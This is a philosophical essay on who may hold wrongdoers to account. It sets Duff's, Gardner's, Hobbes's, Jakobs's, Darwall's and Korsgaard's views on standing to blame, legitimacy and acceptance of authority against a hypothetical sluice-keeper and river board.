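Duff thinks that people accused of crimes answer to their fellow citizens, and that courts call them to account in the citizens' name. He finds traces of this idea in the names of cases. A civil case names the injured person and the person they are suing. English criminal cases name the Crown and the defendant, as though a subject were answering to a sovereign, while American prosecutors bring cases in the name of "the People", "the State" or "the Commonwealth". Duff prefers "People" and "Commonwealth" because in a liberal democracy the law should belong to the citizens.

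Duff thinks that a burglary concerns citizens at the other end of the country because they share the wrong done to the householder and so make it their own. Some theorists say instead that every crime harms everyone, by spreading distrust or by taking unfair advantage of people who keep the law. Duff objects that this misidentifies the wrong, because it is the householder whom the burglar has wronged. Citizens do not share every wrong in this way, and a man who betrays a friend's confidence normally has to answer only to the friend. Duff (2007), in *Answering for Crime*, therefore treats the question of what should be a crime as a question about what people should have to answer for, and to whom, under threat of punishment.

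Long (2014), in *Responsibility, Authority, and the Community of Moral Agents*, explains why Duff resists the view that burglars answer to all moral agents, even though burglary would be wrong without any law. English courts do not try Poles for crimes in Poland. If all humanity had the right to call a criminal to account, the only explanation for this would be convenience, since the witnesses live nearby and a local trial costs less. Duff thinks convenience is not the whole explanation. He thinks it was important that Saddam Hussein stood trial in Iraq, and that the victim of a serious attack would feel let down if a foreign court convicted the attacker. He makes an exception for crimes against humanity, which international courts may try on behalf of everyone.

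Long thinks Duff has set up a false choice, because one can value a community's right to try its own members and still think the wider moral community has a part in the trial. This seems right in the surveyor's case. A foreigner walking along the river when the body surfaced could surely ask the keeper what had happened, and his having no vote in the valley would hardly justify her refusing to answer.

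On Duff's view, the board may question the keeper only if it acts for people to whom she is answerable. If the people of the valley share a political life and set up the board to look after their river, its officers question her on their behalf. If the board's members appointed themselves, opening their letters with "On behalf of the people of the valley" proves very little. Even then, she would still have to answer to her neighbour and the surveyor's family, and perhaps to a meeting called by the people of the valley themselves.

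### Gardner on being able to explain and having to

Gardner (2011), in *Relations of Responsibility*, thinks that his basic responsibility is compatible with Duff's account, even though it involves no B to whom the agent must answer. Basic responsibility is the ability to explain oneself, and nobody can owe an ability to anyone. A singer may owe an audience a concert, but she cannot owe them her ability to sing. In the same way, a person can owe somebody the use of her ability to explain herself. Responsibility in Duff's sense is therefore basic responsibility together with somebody's right that the agent exercise it. Gardner accepts that people use "responsibility" in both senses.

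He also thinks that creatures who can explain themselves cannot help wanting to, which gives them some reason to do it. Often they have better reasons to keep quiet, because the explanation would be hurtful or dull. Showing that they must explain themselves, and to whom, takes a further argument.

Gardner and Duff disagree about that further argument. Duff bases the right to ask on an existing relationship. Citizens answer to their own political community, and visitors answer to it as its guests. Gardner agrees that some rights to ask arise this way. A close friend may ask how you have been treating your grandmother because she is your friend, even though she has no authority to make rules about it. But he thinks a court may demand an explanation only because it has authority to apply the criminal law to the defendant and to rule on his guilt, so it has no right to his explanation if the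 law has no authority over him. Stephen Darwall instead bases authority on accountability.

The law's authority does not normally depend on citizenship either. Gardner relies on Raz's test, under which a rule has authority over a person if treating it as binding helps her act as she should. Gardner was British by birth and had never promised to obey British law, so he would not have betrayed any commitment by cycling through a red light in Oxford. His partner would have, because she made a solemn promise when she became a citizen. He had to stop to the extent that running red lights is dangerous, and he had to stop in Chile or Thailand for the same reason. A pointless rule binds only those who have committed themselves to following it, whether they are natives or visitors. A driver who breaks a speed limit that has no authority over him therefore owes the court no explanation, even if he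 would be wise to offer one.

The keeper can thus be responsible for opening the gate even though the board has no right to question her. She knows why she did it and could tell her sister or a journalist, but that does not oblige her to tell the board. The board may also have a right to ask about one rule and not another. If following its flood levels would stop her from ruining crops, it may have authority over water levels, and so may be entitled to ask about the field. If the rule about Tuesdays doesn't help anyone act better, she need not discuss with the board what she did on Monday.

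Duff and Gardner differ on two variations of the case. Suppose a foreigner had opened the gate. Duff would have to call him a guest of the valley, a description that fits a hiker with a room at the inn but hardly fits a man who crossed the hills at night to avoid the border guards. Gardner can treat both alike, since the flood levels are equally useful to them. Now suppose the keeper is a citizen of the valley who can vote in the board's elections, and the rule about Tuesdays is useless. Duff can say that her fellow citizens may still ask her why she broke their rule. Gardner would say they may not, and he complains that Duff's official view gives silly laws too much credit.

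Gardner seems to have the stronger argument about foreigners. But his account leaves a gap, because the hydrologist's good record would not entitle him to summon the keeper and make her explain why she ignored him. Gardner says only that justifying a court's demand begins with the authority of the law. Asking, as Duff does, whose business the wrong is seems a good next step. The board would then have to show that its rules deserve to be followed and that it is asking on behalf of someone entitled to know.

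### "You have no authority over me" and "You are in no position to blame me"

Suppose the keeper finds out that the board flooded the same field last spring to test a new weir and never paid for the damage. She can now also tell its officers that they are in no position to blame her. In an argument she would probably say this together with "you have no authority over me", but they are separate objections.

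Her denial of the board's authority does not depend on its record, and her complaint about the weir would be just as strong if the board had every right to govern the valley. She can make that complaint while admitting that flooding the field was wrong, because she is denying only that this board may blame her for it. The neighbour, who has never flooded anyone, may still blame her.

The board would also need a different remedy for each complaint. It could resolve the one about the weir within a week or so by admitting what it did and paying the neighbour. But if the board had appointed itself, apologising would not give it a right to rule.

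According to Ray's *In Their Name* (2025), a critic who has lost standing owes it to the wrongdoer not to hold him to account. The wrongdoer may dismiss that critic's blame, but he may not conclude that he himself is blameless. More important considerations can override the critic's duty. Ray also thinks that standing comes in degrees, so a critic's own record may weaken his standing without destroying it.

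### Hypocrisy, complicity and meddling

Most philosophers who write about standing to criticise recognise three ways a critic can lack it: he has done the same sort of thing himself, he contributed to the wrong he is criticising, or the matter is none of his business.

The weir is a case of hypocrisy. *Standing to Punish the Disadvantaged* (Yost 2022) quotes the legal philosopher Victor Tadros's principle that one person ought not to criticise another for an action if he regularly flouts the same standard himself. Tadros argues that the hypocrite behaves as though the reasons that apply to the other person do not apply to him, and so denies that they are equals.

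It is harder to say which criticisms a hypocrite loses the standing to make. Ray rejects the narrow view that a critic loses standing only by committing a similar or worse wrong and failing to make amends. A man who longs to kill someone but has never had the chance seems hypocritical when he condemns murderers. On a broader view, a critic loses standing if he does not care about the values the wrongdoer violated. The result then depends on how specifically those values are described. If picking pockets counts as showing a lack of concern for people's bodily integrity, pickpockets cannot blame murderers, which is absurd. If the values are very specific, murderers lose only the standing to blame other murderers.

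Ray's solution is that a critic who is indifferent to wrongs of a certain seriousness cannot blame others for wrongs that are no more serious. A board that floods fields without a thought could not blame the keeper for a flooded field. It might still blame her for a careless killing, provided it takes proper care of people's lives.

The board would lose that right too if it was complicit in the death. Suppose it sent the surveyor into the culvert, told him it would warn the keeper, and then did not bother. Its officers can hardly reproach her for failing to check. Ray treats complicity as an aggravated form of hypocrisy, because the critic has shown his lack of concern by taking part in what he complains about. The family can still blame the keeper for not looking in the culvert if a reasonable keeper would have looked, and can blame the board as well.

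Meddling is closer to a lack of authority. If the officers ask why the keeper no longer speaks to her brother, she can tell them it is none of their business, even if they get on well with their own brothers. Lacey and Pickard, in *Why Standing to Blame May be Lost* (2021), compare meddling to a court acting outside its jurisdiction.

They also point out that these retorts often settle very little. "Look who's talking" excuses a wrongdoer from answering only until someone with a better record asks. If no such person is available and the matter is serious, the compromised critic may have to go ahead anyway. In ordinary life, he can also admit his own part and suggest that the two of them talk it over. The board could do much the same about the weir.

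### Offenders whom the state has wronged

Duff thinks a state can lose its standing much as a person can. Yost describes a fourteen-year-old girl who ran away from a group home in Florida, broke into a house and fired a shotgun at the deputies who came for her. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder. In the two years since she had become its ward, the state had moved her through five group homes, a foster home and four mental hospitals, and had given her only one month of residential therapy. Many people would feel uneasy about Florida passing judgment on her, even if they thought she knew exactly what she was doing.

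Duff's argument would explain why. As Chau (2012), in *Duff on the Legitimacy of Punishment of Socially Deprived Offenders*, sets it out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Courts can legitimately punish an offender only if they have the standing to blame him or call him to account.
2. Courts act in the name of the whole political community, so they have that standing only if the community has it.
3. Our community has treated deprived offenders unjustly and has therefore lost its right to blame them. It has not treated other offenders unjustly, so it keeps its right to blame them.
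4. Punishing deprived offenders is therefore illegitimate in a way that punishing other offenders is not.

None of this implies that deprived offenders are less responsible for their crimes, or that they have no duty to obey the law. According to Yost, Duff discusses the duty to obey separately. A state may exclude some people so completely from its political life and its benefits that they no longer have this duty, and it then has no right to try them for breaking laws that do not bind them. Their objection would be a version of "you have no authority over me". The argument about standing is meant for less extreme injustice, where the duty to obey remains and the offender can say only that the state is in no position to blame him.

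The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Duff defends it by arguing that the law has a right to blame people because it expresses the community's values, above all equal concern and respect for its members. A community that persistently denies these to some people, and won't answer for doing so, cannot rightly condemn them for showing too little concern for others. He adds that those who call others to account must also answer to them. Since most crimes show a lack of concern for somebody, he concludes that the community loses its standing to condemn the people it has excluded, even for the most serious crimes.

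Tadros reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that the state is complicit. Poverty makes people more likely to commit crimes. A state that knows this and knowingly creates poverty, or lets it continue when it could relieve it, shares responsibility for the crimes that result. The state should then be tried alongside the offender as a kind of "co-defendant", so it cannot also be the offender's judge.

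Duff and Tadros think the state should usually still punish deprived offenders, because letting them go would wrong their victims, who are often poor themselves. They regard the punishment as an unavoidable injustice. Tadros would make an exception for victimless crimes, and Duff for acts that are wrong only because a rule forbids them. Yost objects that punishment needs a justification, and that a state with no standing to condemn these offenders can hardly be entitled to punish them as severely as it punishes anyone else. This criticism is fair, because the victim's claim might explain why the state should do something, but not why losing standing should make no difference to the sentence.

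The river board could be in the position Tadros describes. Suppose it has sent the farms' water to a mill for ten years, knowing that someone would eventually get desperate and open the sluice. It would then share responsibility for the flood with the keeper. On Tadros's reasoning, it would have no standing to blame her, but it might still have to act, because the neighbour has lost his crops and deserves more than being told that everyone is at fault.

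Matravers, in *Who's Still Standing?* (2006), doubts that the ordinary idea of a person's standing carries over to states. He also asks when a state loses its standing and for which offences. According to Chau, he answers that a state that distributes wealth unjustly can still have the right to blame the poor for some kinds of crime. For example, a government that taxes people unfairly can still care a great deal about preventing murder.

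This is a serious difficulty for Duff. He can reply that unfair taxation and murder both show a lack of concern for others, but almost every crime does that, whoever commits it. Yost draws the awkward conclusion that a state guilty of such a lack of concern has also lost its standing to blame a rich man who robs his clients. Duff's contrast between deprived and rich offenders would then disappear. Ray thinks Duff's side can recover some of this contrast by appealing to the state's complicity, which gives deprived offenders a stronger complaint than rich ones. Yost thinks unjust states are complicit in the crimes of the rich too, but the case for this is weaker, at least where nothing the state did made the rich man more likely to steal.

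### In whose name a court acts

Chau disputes the premise that courts act for the whole political community. Even in an unjust society, some people have not wronged deprived offenders, perhaps because they campaigned for the poor and gave away much of their income. These citizens still have the standing to blame, and Chau argues that a court could act for them alone. Chau compares this to the case of a person who has promised both his parents that he will go to university. If his father releases him from the promise, his sister can still hold him to it on their mother's behalf.

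The just citizens have not asked any court to act for them. Chau answers that somebody could ask them, and that they could authorise the courts by letter. Most people have never expressly authorised a court to blame anyone, rich or poor. A court that acts for only some citizens also need not resemble a lynch mob. Lynch mobs are objectionable because they act in anger, ignore procedure and break the law, and a court could represent fewer people without doing any of these things.

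Ray reaches a related conclusion with an example. Rowdy holds a house party, and his guests trespass on his neighbour's land and damage her fence. The elected representative of the community suspends some of his privileges and demands that he make amends. The representative had encouraged him to hold the party and lent him the sound system, so if she were complaining on her own account, he could tell her that she was just as bad. But she is acting for the community, most of whose members have never disturbed anyone, and her conduct does not cancel his duty to answer to them. If states also act in their people's name, their hypocrisy and complicity are not enough to deprive them of standing.

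Duff's side could answer that the citizens have lost their standing too. Ray considers whether they might have lost it as a body, or whether most of them might have lost it as individuals. Ray thinks a body of citizens is too loose a group to have done wrong or to have a duty to refrain from blaming anyone, since it is more like the passengers on an underground line than a company. As individuals, most citizens are still in a position to condemn murder and assault, so at worst the state would lose its standing over minor offences.

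Chau and Ray's argument helps an overseer that represents other people. It is not obvious that the river board does, because nobody elected its members. A legitimate board could demand an answer on the valley's behalf, whatever its own officers had done. If this board cannot act for the valley, its officers are asking only for themselves, and the weir counts fully against them. The keeper's objections about authority and hypocrisy are distinct, but the first therefore makes the second harder to answer.

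The board might acquire the right to ask. Ray mentions theories on which a state can represent people who would consent to it, or who ought to, even if they never have. If the farmers have a duty to accept some board and this is the only one that works, it may represent them. It could also ask on behalf of particular people. If the surveyor's family ask the officers to find out how he died, the keeper should answer, because the officers are asking for the family.

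### Holding people to account without blaming them

Nicola Lacey, a legal scholar, and Hanna Pickard, a philosopher, think Duff and Tadros are wrong to treat criminal justice as a form of blame. In their example, a parent goes out and leaves an older son in charge, telling him to send his younger sister to her room if she misbehaves. He provokes her until she throws things and turns over the furniture, then sends her to her room. He is clearly complicit in the tantrum, but he still has the authority to send her upstairs. If he let her wreck the house because he had lost his standing to blame her, he would be in trouble both for provoking her and for failing to stop her.

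Lacey and Pickard argue that he keeps his authority because it exists to regulate her behaviour, not to condemn it. If he also stood at the foot of the stairs taunting her, she could fairly shout back that he had made her do it. Their second example is a therapist who misuses drugs and is treating a client with the same problem. She would be a hypocrite if she reproached the client, but she can still challenge him about what the drugs are doing to his life, because that is part of her job. She may even do it better because she knows the problem first-hand.

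In their view, criminal law is more like this therapist than like an indignant neighbour. Its main purposes are to reduce harm and help offenders change. A court has to find that the defendant broke the law and met the conditions for being held to account, which they call detached blame. It need not add the anger and contempt of affective blame. They point out that many legal systems already have offences that require no fault, which makes more sense if the aim is regulation. *Accountability in Criminal Justice* (2023) likewise calls justice and moral accountability "odd bedfellows", because moral accountability is personal, whereas a political society achieves justice together.

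Duff would reply that a criminal conviction condemns the offender as a wrongdoer, whatever else it does. This is surely true of most criminal courts. Judges tell defendants that they have behaved wickedly, and the public expects them to. Lacey and Pickard are partly proposing a different kind of court, so their defence covers existing courts only as far as those courts limit themselves to regulation. A judge who lectures a deprived offender on respect for others is in the same position as the brother at the foot of the stairs.

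Overseers who want to keep condemning people can also acknowledge their own complicity. Ewing (2023), in *Do Unjust States Have the Standing to Blame?*, argues that much of the worry is about what a state says when it condemns an offender, and that such an acknowledgment can deal with this. The river board might write to the keeper that she was wrong to flood the field, that the board was also wrong to flood it last spring, and that the board has now paid for the damage.

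This helps an overseer that has legitimate authority but has behaved badly. If the board is legitimate, its officers can require the keeper to attend a hearing and to stop opening the gate, even though they flooded the field themselves, but they should not moralize to her. For Lacey and Pickard, hypocrisy and complicity do not by themselves remove an institution's authority to do its job.

But their distinction between regulating and blaming does not answer someone who rejects the overseer's authority. The brother may send his sister upstairs because a parent with the right to do so put him in charge. Lacey and Pickard grant that the example changes if the parent is abusive and has no authority to pass on. The keeper likewise objects that the board lacks authority.

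An overseer with no legitimacy loses more authority on their account than on Duff's. They hold that severe injustice, of the kind authoritarian governments commit, puts the legitimacy of the whole state in question. Their examples of authoritarian methods include seizing power by force and keeping people from voting. If a state is illegitimate, it has no authority to hold anyone in its territory to account, including people who have benefited greatly from it. On Duff's argument about standing, the state keeps its right to call the rich to account, and it can recover much of its standing over the poor by making itself answerable for what it has done to them.

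Lacey and Pickard are reluctant to say that a state has reached this point. They admit that the line is hard to draw, and they worry that a state without authority would lose the chance to prevent further harm by engaging with offenders, a case of "two wrongs making a right". Even then, other people could call an offender to account. If the river board is illegitimate, the neighbour can still ask the keeper to pay for his crops, and the surveyor's family can still ask her how he died. But the people of the valley would have to set up a body with the right to summon her to a hearing.

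## Whether accountability depends on the agent's acceptance

Suppose the people of the valley do set up a new river board. They elect its members, its rules are sensible, and it has never flooded anyone's field. The sluice-keeper opens the gate against its orders. When its officers summon her, she replies that she never agreed to be subject to the board and will not answer to it. She can no longer complain that the board appointed itself or that its officers are hypocrites, so her only remaining objection is that she does not accept it.

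Some bodies can hold people accountable only if those people accept their authority. A chess club can fine its members but not a passer-by, and a member who dislikes the fines can resign. If the board is like a chess club, the keeper has resigned and is no longer accountable to it. The best-known writer to apply this reasoning to states thought it would leave her much worse off.

### Hobbes on denying subjection

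In "Of Punishments and Rewards," chapter 28 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes, who defended absolute sovereignty, defines punishment as an evil that a public authority inflicts on someone for an act or omission that the same authority judges to be a breach of the law. The aim must be to make people more willing to obey.

Hobbes draws eleven conclusions from this definition, and several of them protect offenders. The authorities commit an act of hostility, rather than punish, if they harm someone without first publicly judging that he broke the law, harm him for something that no law forbade when he did it, or exceed the penalty that the law set. If a board fined the keeper twenty pounds under a rule that set the fine at ten, the extra ten pounds would be an act of hostility.

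The last of the eleven conclusions takes these protections away from anyone who denies being a subject:

1. Only a person who is subject to the law can break it.
2. A declared enemy either was never subject to the law, or was once subject to it and now professes not to be, and so denies that he can break it.
3. Harm done to a declared enemy is therefore hostility and not punishment.
4. In declared hostility, it is lawful to inflict any evil.
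5. A subject who knowingly and deliberately denies the sovereign's authority, by word or deed, becomes an enemy of this kind.
6. The sovereign may therefore make him suffer anything it chooses, whatever penalty the law had fixed for treason.

Hobbes argues that a rebel who denies being a subject also denies the punishment set by law, since legal penalties are for subjects. He calls rebellion "but war renewed", and in war the victor does not have to separate the guilty from the innocent. He accepts that the sovereign's vengeance may extend to the rebel's unborn descendants in the third and fourth generation.

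Treating a rebel as an enemy is a smaller step in Hobbes's system than it would be in most others, because of where he thinks the right to punish comes from. Nobody can promise not to resist violence against himself, so the subjects cannot have given the sovereign a right to hurt them. But before there were states, everyone had a right to do whatever he thought necessary for his own preservation, including killing. The subjects gave up this right when they set up a state, and the sovereign kept his. Punishment is therefore the old right of war, which the sovereign exercises within rules when he deals with subjects, and a rebel loses the protection of those rules.

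Two keepers could each flood the same field and ruin a neighbour's crops to the same extent. One admits that she should have obeyed the board and pays ten pounds. The other denies that the board is her sovereign, and Hobbes would let the board take her house or her life.

Hobbes's argument goes wrong between the second step and the third. A person who denies that she is subject to the law may be mistaken, just as a man who denies that he owes a debt may still owe it. If her denial does not end her subjection, she is a subject who has broken the law and should receive the penalty it sets. If it does, subjection lasts only as long as each subject likes. Hobbes could not accept this, since he says earlier in *Leviathan* that subjects may not cast off their monarch without his permission. His argument needs her denial to remove her protections without ending her duties.

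One could defend Hobbes on grounds of fairness, arguing that someone who renounces the law can hardly complain when others withhold its benefits from her. This has some force against the keeper. But an ordinary thief also refuses to do his part, and Hobbes lets him keep the benefit of fixed penalties. Other people in the valley also have an interest in the board keeping to its own rules, particularly if the board decides whose words amount to a denial.

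Hobbes's fourth conclusion is that harm inflicted by a usurper, or by judges whom the sovereign has not authorised, is also hostility. This would help the keeper if the old, self-appointed board were still in charge. The keeper and the board could then each call the other an enemy, and neither would be holding the other to account.

### Jakobs's criminal law for enemies

Günther Jakobs, a professor of criminal law at Bonn, developed a modern version of this position. He first wrote about a "criminal law for enemies" in 1985, and his *Bürgerstrafrecht und Feindstrafrecht* (2004) contrasts it with a criminal law for citizens. Criminal law for citizens treats the offender as a rational person who, by his act, asserts that the rule does not count. Punishment contradicts him and confirms that the rule still holds. Criminal law for enemies treats the offender as a source of danger and coerces him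 to remove that danger.

Jakobs thinks ordinary criminals are citizens. He imagines a nephew who kills his rich uncle to get his inheritance sooner. The nephew is not attacking the state or even the institution of property, because he hopes the state will protect his own life and the money he inherits. He wants everyone's life and property to be secure and also wants to be allowed to kill his uncle, which is impossible.

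Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Johann Gottlieb Fichte took a harsher view. Both based the state on a contract and thought that a criminal broke it. For Rousseau, a wrongdoer who attacks the laws of society stops being a member of it and dies as an enemy. Fichte held that anyone who breaks the contract on a single point, strictly speaking, loses all his rights, though most criminals can earn them back by serving a sentence. He thought that a deliberate murderer cannot, and becomes a thing, like a head of cattle.

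Jakobs rejects this for two reasons. An offender has a right to set things right with society, which requires him to remain a person in law. He also has a duty to make amends, and only persons have duties. A criminal therefore cannot leave society by committing a crime. If Jakobs is right, the keeper cannot escape the board's questions by opening the gate.

Jakobs makes an exception for people who have presumably turned away from the law for good, or at least decisively. They may have done so in their attitudes, as he thinks some sex offenders have, in how they earn a living, as drug dealers have, or by joining a criminal or terrorist organisation. The extreme case is the terrorist, whom he defines as someone who denies the legitimacy of the legal order in principle and therefore aims to destroy it.

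Jakobs justifies the exception by arguing that rules and the status of being a person both need some support from the facts. If I have good grounds to expect that someone will rob or kill me in the park, I will not walk there, even if I am certain that he has no right to do so. People cannot rely on a rule that others constantly break. In the same way, Jakobs argues, the state can go on treating someone as a person only if he gives some assurance that he will generally act like one by keeping the law. He can still give that assurance after a single crime, but not if he has a settled hostility to the law.

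The state can act against someone it treats as an enemy long before he has attacked anyone. A man who kills alone becomes punishable only when he starts to carry out his plan, but the leader of a terrorist group is punishable for founding it, perhaps years before any attack. Jakobs gives the penalty as three to fifteen years in prison, compared with five to fifteen for attempted manslaughter. He says this is really preventive detention under the name of punishment. The authorities may also tap the suspect's telephone and send undercover agents to watch him. In extreme cases, German law lets them cut a prisoner off from his lawyer. As an example outside the courts, Jakobs points to the war that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which states tried to capture or kill terrorists and accepted the deaths of innocent people as collateral damage.

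An enemy need not lose all his rights. A man in preventive detention keeps his property, and the state may hold back from doing all it is free to do, so that peace remains possible later. But Jakobs thinks that this kind of law belongs only to everyone else, as part of their right to security, and is merely force against the enemy.

Jakobs cites Hobbes as a predecessor who kept ordinary criminals inside the law and put only traitors outside it, but corrects him in a footnote. Hobbes had said that the essence of rebellion was renouncing subjection. Jakobs replies that nobody can give notice to an institution, and that the essence of rebellion is ending subjection in fact. The keeper would therefore become an enemy only if she became a standing danger, not by writing to tell the board that she is no longer its subject.

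Jakobs's definition of a terrorist is less careful, because it moves from denying the legal order's legitimacy to wanting to destroy it. Many people deny its legitimacy without wanting to destroy it, including Simmons and the keeper, who would be content if the board left her sluice alone. Conversely, a contract killer may be dangerous for thirty years without having an opinion about legitimacy. Jakobs's reasons for treating people as enemies all concern how dangerous they are, so denying legitimacy matters to his theory only as a weak sign of danger.

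### Whether Jakobs describes or recommends

The German criminal lawyers Albin Eser and Bernd Schünemann were early critics of Jakobs's idea. Much of the later debate is about whether Jakobs was describing the criminal law of his time or recommending that states treat some people as enemies.

Much of the 2004 essay reads as description. Jakobs says at the start that the two kinds of criminal law are ideal types, or opposite poles of a single world, and that either rarely occurs in pure form. A court trying an everyday offence also aims partly to prevent the next one, and a court that gives a terrorist the usual rights of a defendant treats him, at least formally, as a person.

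Jakobs also complains that legislators have spread enemy law too widely. In the 1870s a Belgian named Duchesne offered to kill the German chancellor Bismarck for money. German law did not then punish the preparation of a crime, so in 1876 the legislature made such offers punishable by up to five years in prison. In 1943 the Nazi government tied the penalty to that of the planned crime, and nobody has since reversed the change. Jakobs objects that a measure which may suit terrorists now covers people who plan a simple robbery. He would rather keep enemy law separate and label it openly than mix it into the law that applies to everyone.

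Jakobs not only describes enemy law but recommends it for some people. He writes that if someone gives no sufficient assurance that he will behave as a person, the state *may not* go on treating him as one, because that would violate other people's right to security. In his summary he says that citizens have to make war on such a person as an enemy. A claim about what a state may not do is a recommendation, despite what he says about ideal types at the start of the essay. His defenders can fairly say that he wants to confine enemy law to a few people.

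Immanuel Kant's followers object that nobody can forfeit personhood. In his *Doctrine of Right* (1797), Kant says that a court may deprive a criminal of his civil personality, his standing as a citizen, but that his innate personality still protects him from being treated as a thing. On this view, society doesn't grant people personhood on the condition that they behave reliably.

Jakobs cites a footnote in Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) in support of his view. Kant says that a man who lives near me in a lawless condition wrongs me just by doing so, because he is a constant threat. I may compel him either to enter a common lawful condition with me or to leave my neighbourhood. Jakobs takes leaving the neighbourhood to include preventive detention, and concludes that I need not treat the man as a person.

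The passage hardly supports Jakobs's reading. Having to move away is different from being imprisoned, and compelling someone to live under law with me makes sense only if I think him capable of it. Kant also denied any right of revolution and held that even rebels remain punishable. Jakobs admits in a footnote that his reading conflicts with Kant's strict position on lying, and says that Kant neglected the extent to which personhood depends on reciprocity. A Kantian would reply that Kant rejected this point rather than neglected it.

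Jakobs's own argument against Rousseau and Fichte creates more problems for his claim that a terrorist can stop being a person. He said that criminals must remain persons because they owe amends, and only persons can owe anything. A terrorist who has killed forty people surely owes amends too, but if he has stopped being a person, he owes his victims' families nothing.

### Pufendorf on obligations and threats

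The opposing tradition begins with Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist of the generation after Hobbes, who asked how an obligation differs from a threat. In *De Officio Hominis et Civis Juxta Legem Naturalem Libri Duo* (1673), he argues that to oblige someone, a superior needs both the power to harm those who resist and just grounds for limiting their freedom. He has such grounds if he has done them some conspicuous good, if he wishes them well and can provide for them better than they can themselves, or if they have agreed to his control. If he has only power, he can frighten people into obeying, but they have no reason to continue once the fear goes, and if he has only just grounds, they can ignore him with impunity.

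An obligation also affects how a person judges herself. Pufendorf calls it "a kind of bridle" on her freedom. She can still break the rule, but if she does, she has to acknowledge that she did wrong, and if she suffers for it, she will think she deserved it. A traveller whom a robber beats for hiding his purse does not think he deserved the beating.

Stephen Darwall, an American philosopher, has built a theory of morality on this remark, which he calls Pufendorf's Point in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). As *Obligation without Rule* explains, anyone who makes a demand presupposes that the other person can make the same demand of herself. If she couldn't, people might trick or overpower her, but they could not obligate her. Darwall's article *Pufendorf on Morality, Sociability, and Moral Powers* (2012) contrasts the way human beings defer to God, in Pufendorf's view, with the way elephant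 seals defer to a dominant male. Pufendorf thought that morality came from God's commands and that human beings recognise God's authority to direct them and call them to account.

Pufendorf writes that nobody can rightfully impose a necessity on a man who does not recognise a superior. He probably means a man who *has* no superior. Read by itself, the sentence would make every obligation depend on acceptance, which would favour the keeper. But Pufendorf is explaining there why human beings can have obligations at all, and one of his reasons is that they are not free from the power of a superior. He also treats agreement as only one of the grounds for authority, and says that ignorance of the law does not release anyone from it.

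### The capacity to accept a demand

*Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (Darwall, 2007) applies the idea to law. Suppose a man is standing on your foot. You could show him that you are in pain, and he might move because pain is bad, which is also a reason for a bystander to pull him off. Or you could demand that he move. The demand gives him a different sort of reason, because it assumes that you have the authority to make it and that he is accountable to you if he ignores it.

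In Darwall's view, when you demand that a man who is standing on your foot get off it, you have to assume that he is capable of holding himself responsible. You cannot sensibly hold him responsible for staying there if he is unable to see, even after you point it out, that he ought to move. By contrast, you can advise a friend to take her medicine without assuming that she could ever understand why it is good for her.

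Darwall thinks this is true even where the authority is very unequal. For example, a sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups and, when he hesitates, reminds him that she can put him in detention. The reminder is part of holding him responsible if she has authority over him, but only a threat if she doesn't. In giving the order, she assumes that he can freely accept her authority and direct himself accordingly.

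The sergeant can blame the private even if he does not accept her authority. He may think that she is a fool and the army is a racket. She only has to believe that he could recognise a valid order and act on it. If blame required soldiers to accept her authority, she could blame only those who already blamed themselves, and the worst offenders would be immune because they were unrepentant.

Darwall does require that an authority be able to justify itself to the people it claims to govern in a way that respects their equal standing as persons, so that one can reasonably expect them to accept it. If the old board could offer the keeper only its charter and its padlocks, it had no authority over her. But it lacked authority because it lacked a justification, so it would also have had no authority over a neighbour who accepted everything it said. If the new board can justify itself to the keeper,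 it has authority over her even if she rejects it.

The way the keeper rejects the board is also good evidence that she has this capacity. When she tells the officers "You have no right to give me orders," she is demanding that they leave her alone, and she expects them to do so because they see that the demand is justified. Darwall argues that anyone who makes any demand presupposes that she and the person she addresses can make claims on each other. The keeper can still deny that the board has any special authority, but if she complains that its officers are wronging her, she cannot consistently hold that nobody may call anybody to account.

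A more thorough rejecter would make no demands. Darwall imagines a man who scrupulously avoids stepping on anyone's feet and thinks no reason for doing anything could be weightier than his reason for this, but denies that anyone, even God, may demand it of him. This position is coherent. Darwall says only that the man cannot think he is morally obligated to keep off people's feet, or that they have a right to have him do so.

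The man could still be wrong about that. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall treats some moral demands as being in force whether or not anyone has voiced them. *Bipolar Obligation* (Darwall 2013) distinguishes two kinds of authority that such a man would be denying. The person whose foot he steps on has an individual authority to insist on an apology or to forgive him. Everyone, including the man himself, also shares an authority, as a member of the moral community, to blame him. Likewise, whether or not the keeper agrees, her neighbour has a claim on her for his crops, and the rest of the valley may blame her for ruining them.

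It can be hard to tell whether a person is unwilling or unable to accept a demand. *Obligation without Rule* discusses Bartleby, the copyist in Herman Melville's story, who answers requests from his employer, a lawyer, by saying that he would prefer not to. He claims no right to refuse and offers no excuse. When the lawyer begs him to be reasonable, he replies that he "would prefer not to be a little bit reasonable". The lawyer still goes on giving him reasons and asking for his, and one explanation is that he wrongly believes Bartleby can respond to them. The keeper, by contrast, clearly can respond to reasons, because the keeper argues back.

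### Korsgaard's criticism

Darwall holds that people discover their power to bind themselves only by making demands on one another and responding to them. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, thinks this is the wrong place to start. In *Autonomy and the Second Person Within* (2007), she objects that it makes morality look optional, since someone might never resent anyone or hold anyone, herself included, to anything. Darwall replies that this is psychologically very difficult, and mentions that even Stalin resented others and tried to justify himself, but he grants that it is not incoherent. Korsgaard asks why such a person should have the kind of reasons Darwall describes, and how, on his account, she could ever find out that she had them.

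She also doubts that giving orders commits people to as much as Darwall thinks. Suppose a commander and a soldier both believe it is simply a fact about the world that inferiors should submit to superiors. The commander gives orders and the soldier obeys and feels accountable, but neither seems to have committed himself to the equal dignity of persons.

Korsgaard begins with a single person thinking about what to do. When the keeper notices that she is inclined to open the gate, she can ask herself whether the state of the farms is a good reason to open it. If she decides it is, she has made a rule for herself and is answerable to herself for keeping it. Korsgaard calls the self she answers to the second person within. The keeper may refuse to talk to the board, the neighbour and everyone else in the valley, but she cannot avoid this conversation with herself, because she has it whenever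 she acts for a reason.

The criticism seems right about where the capacity comes from, since a person who could not hold herself to anything would not learn to do so by hearing someone else's demands. But Korsgaard concedes that her own starting point shows only that the keeper owes it to herself to treat her neighbour in a certain way. To show that the keeper owes it to him, Korsgaard says, one needs Darwall's idea of a demand that one person may make of another.

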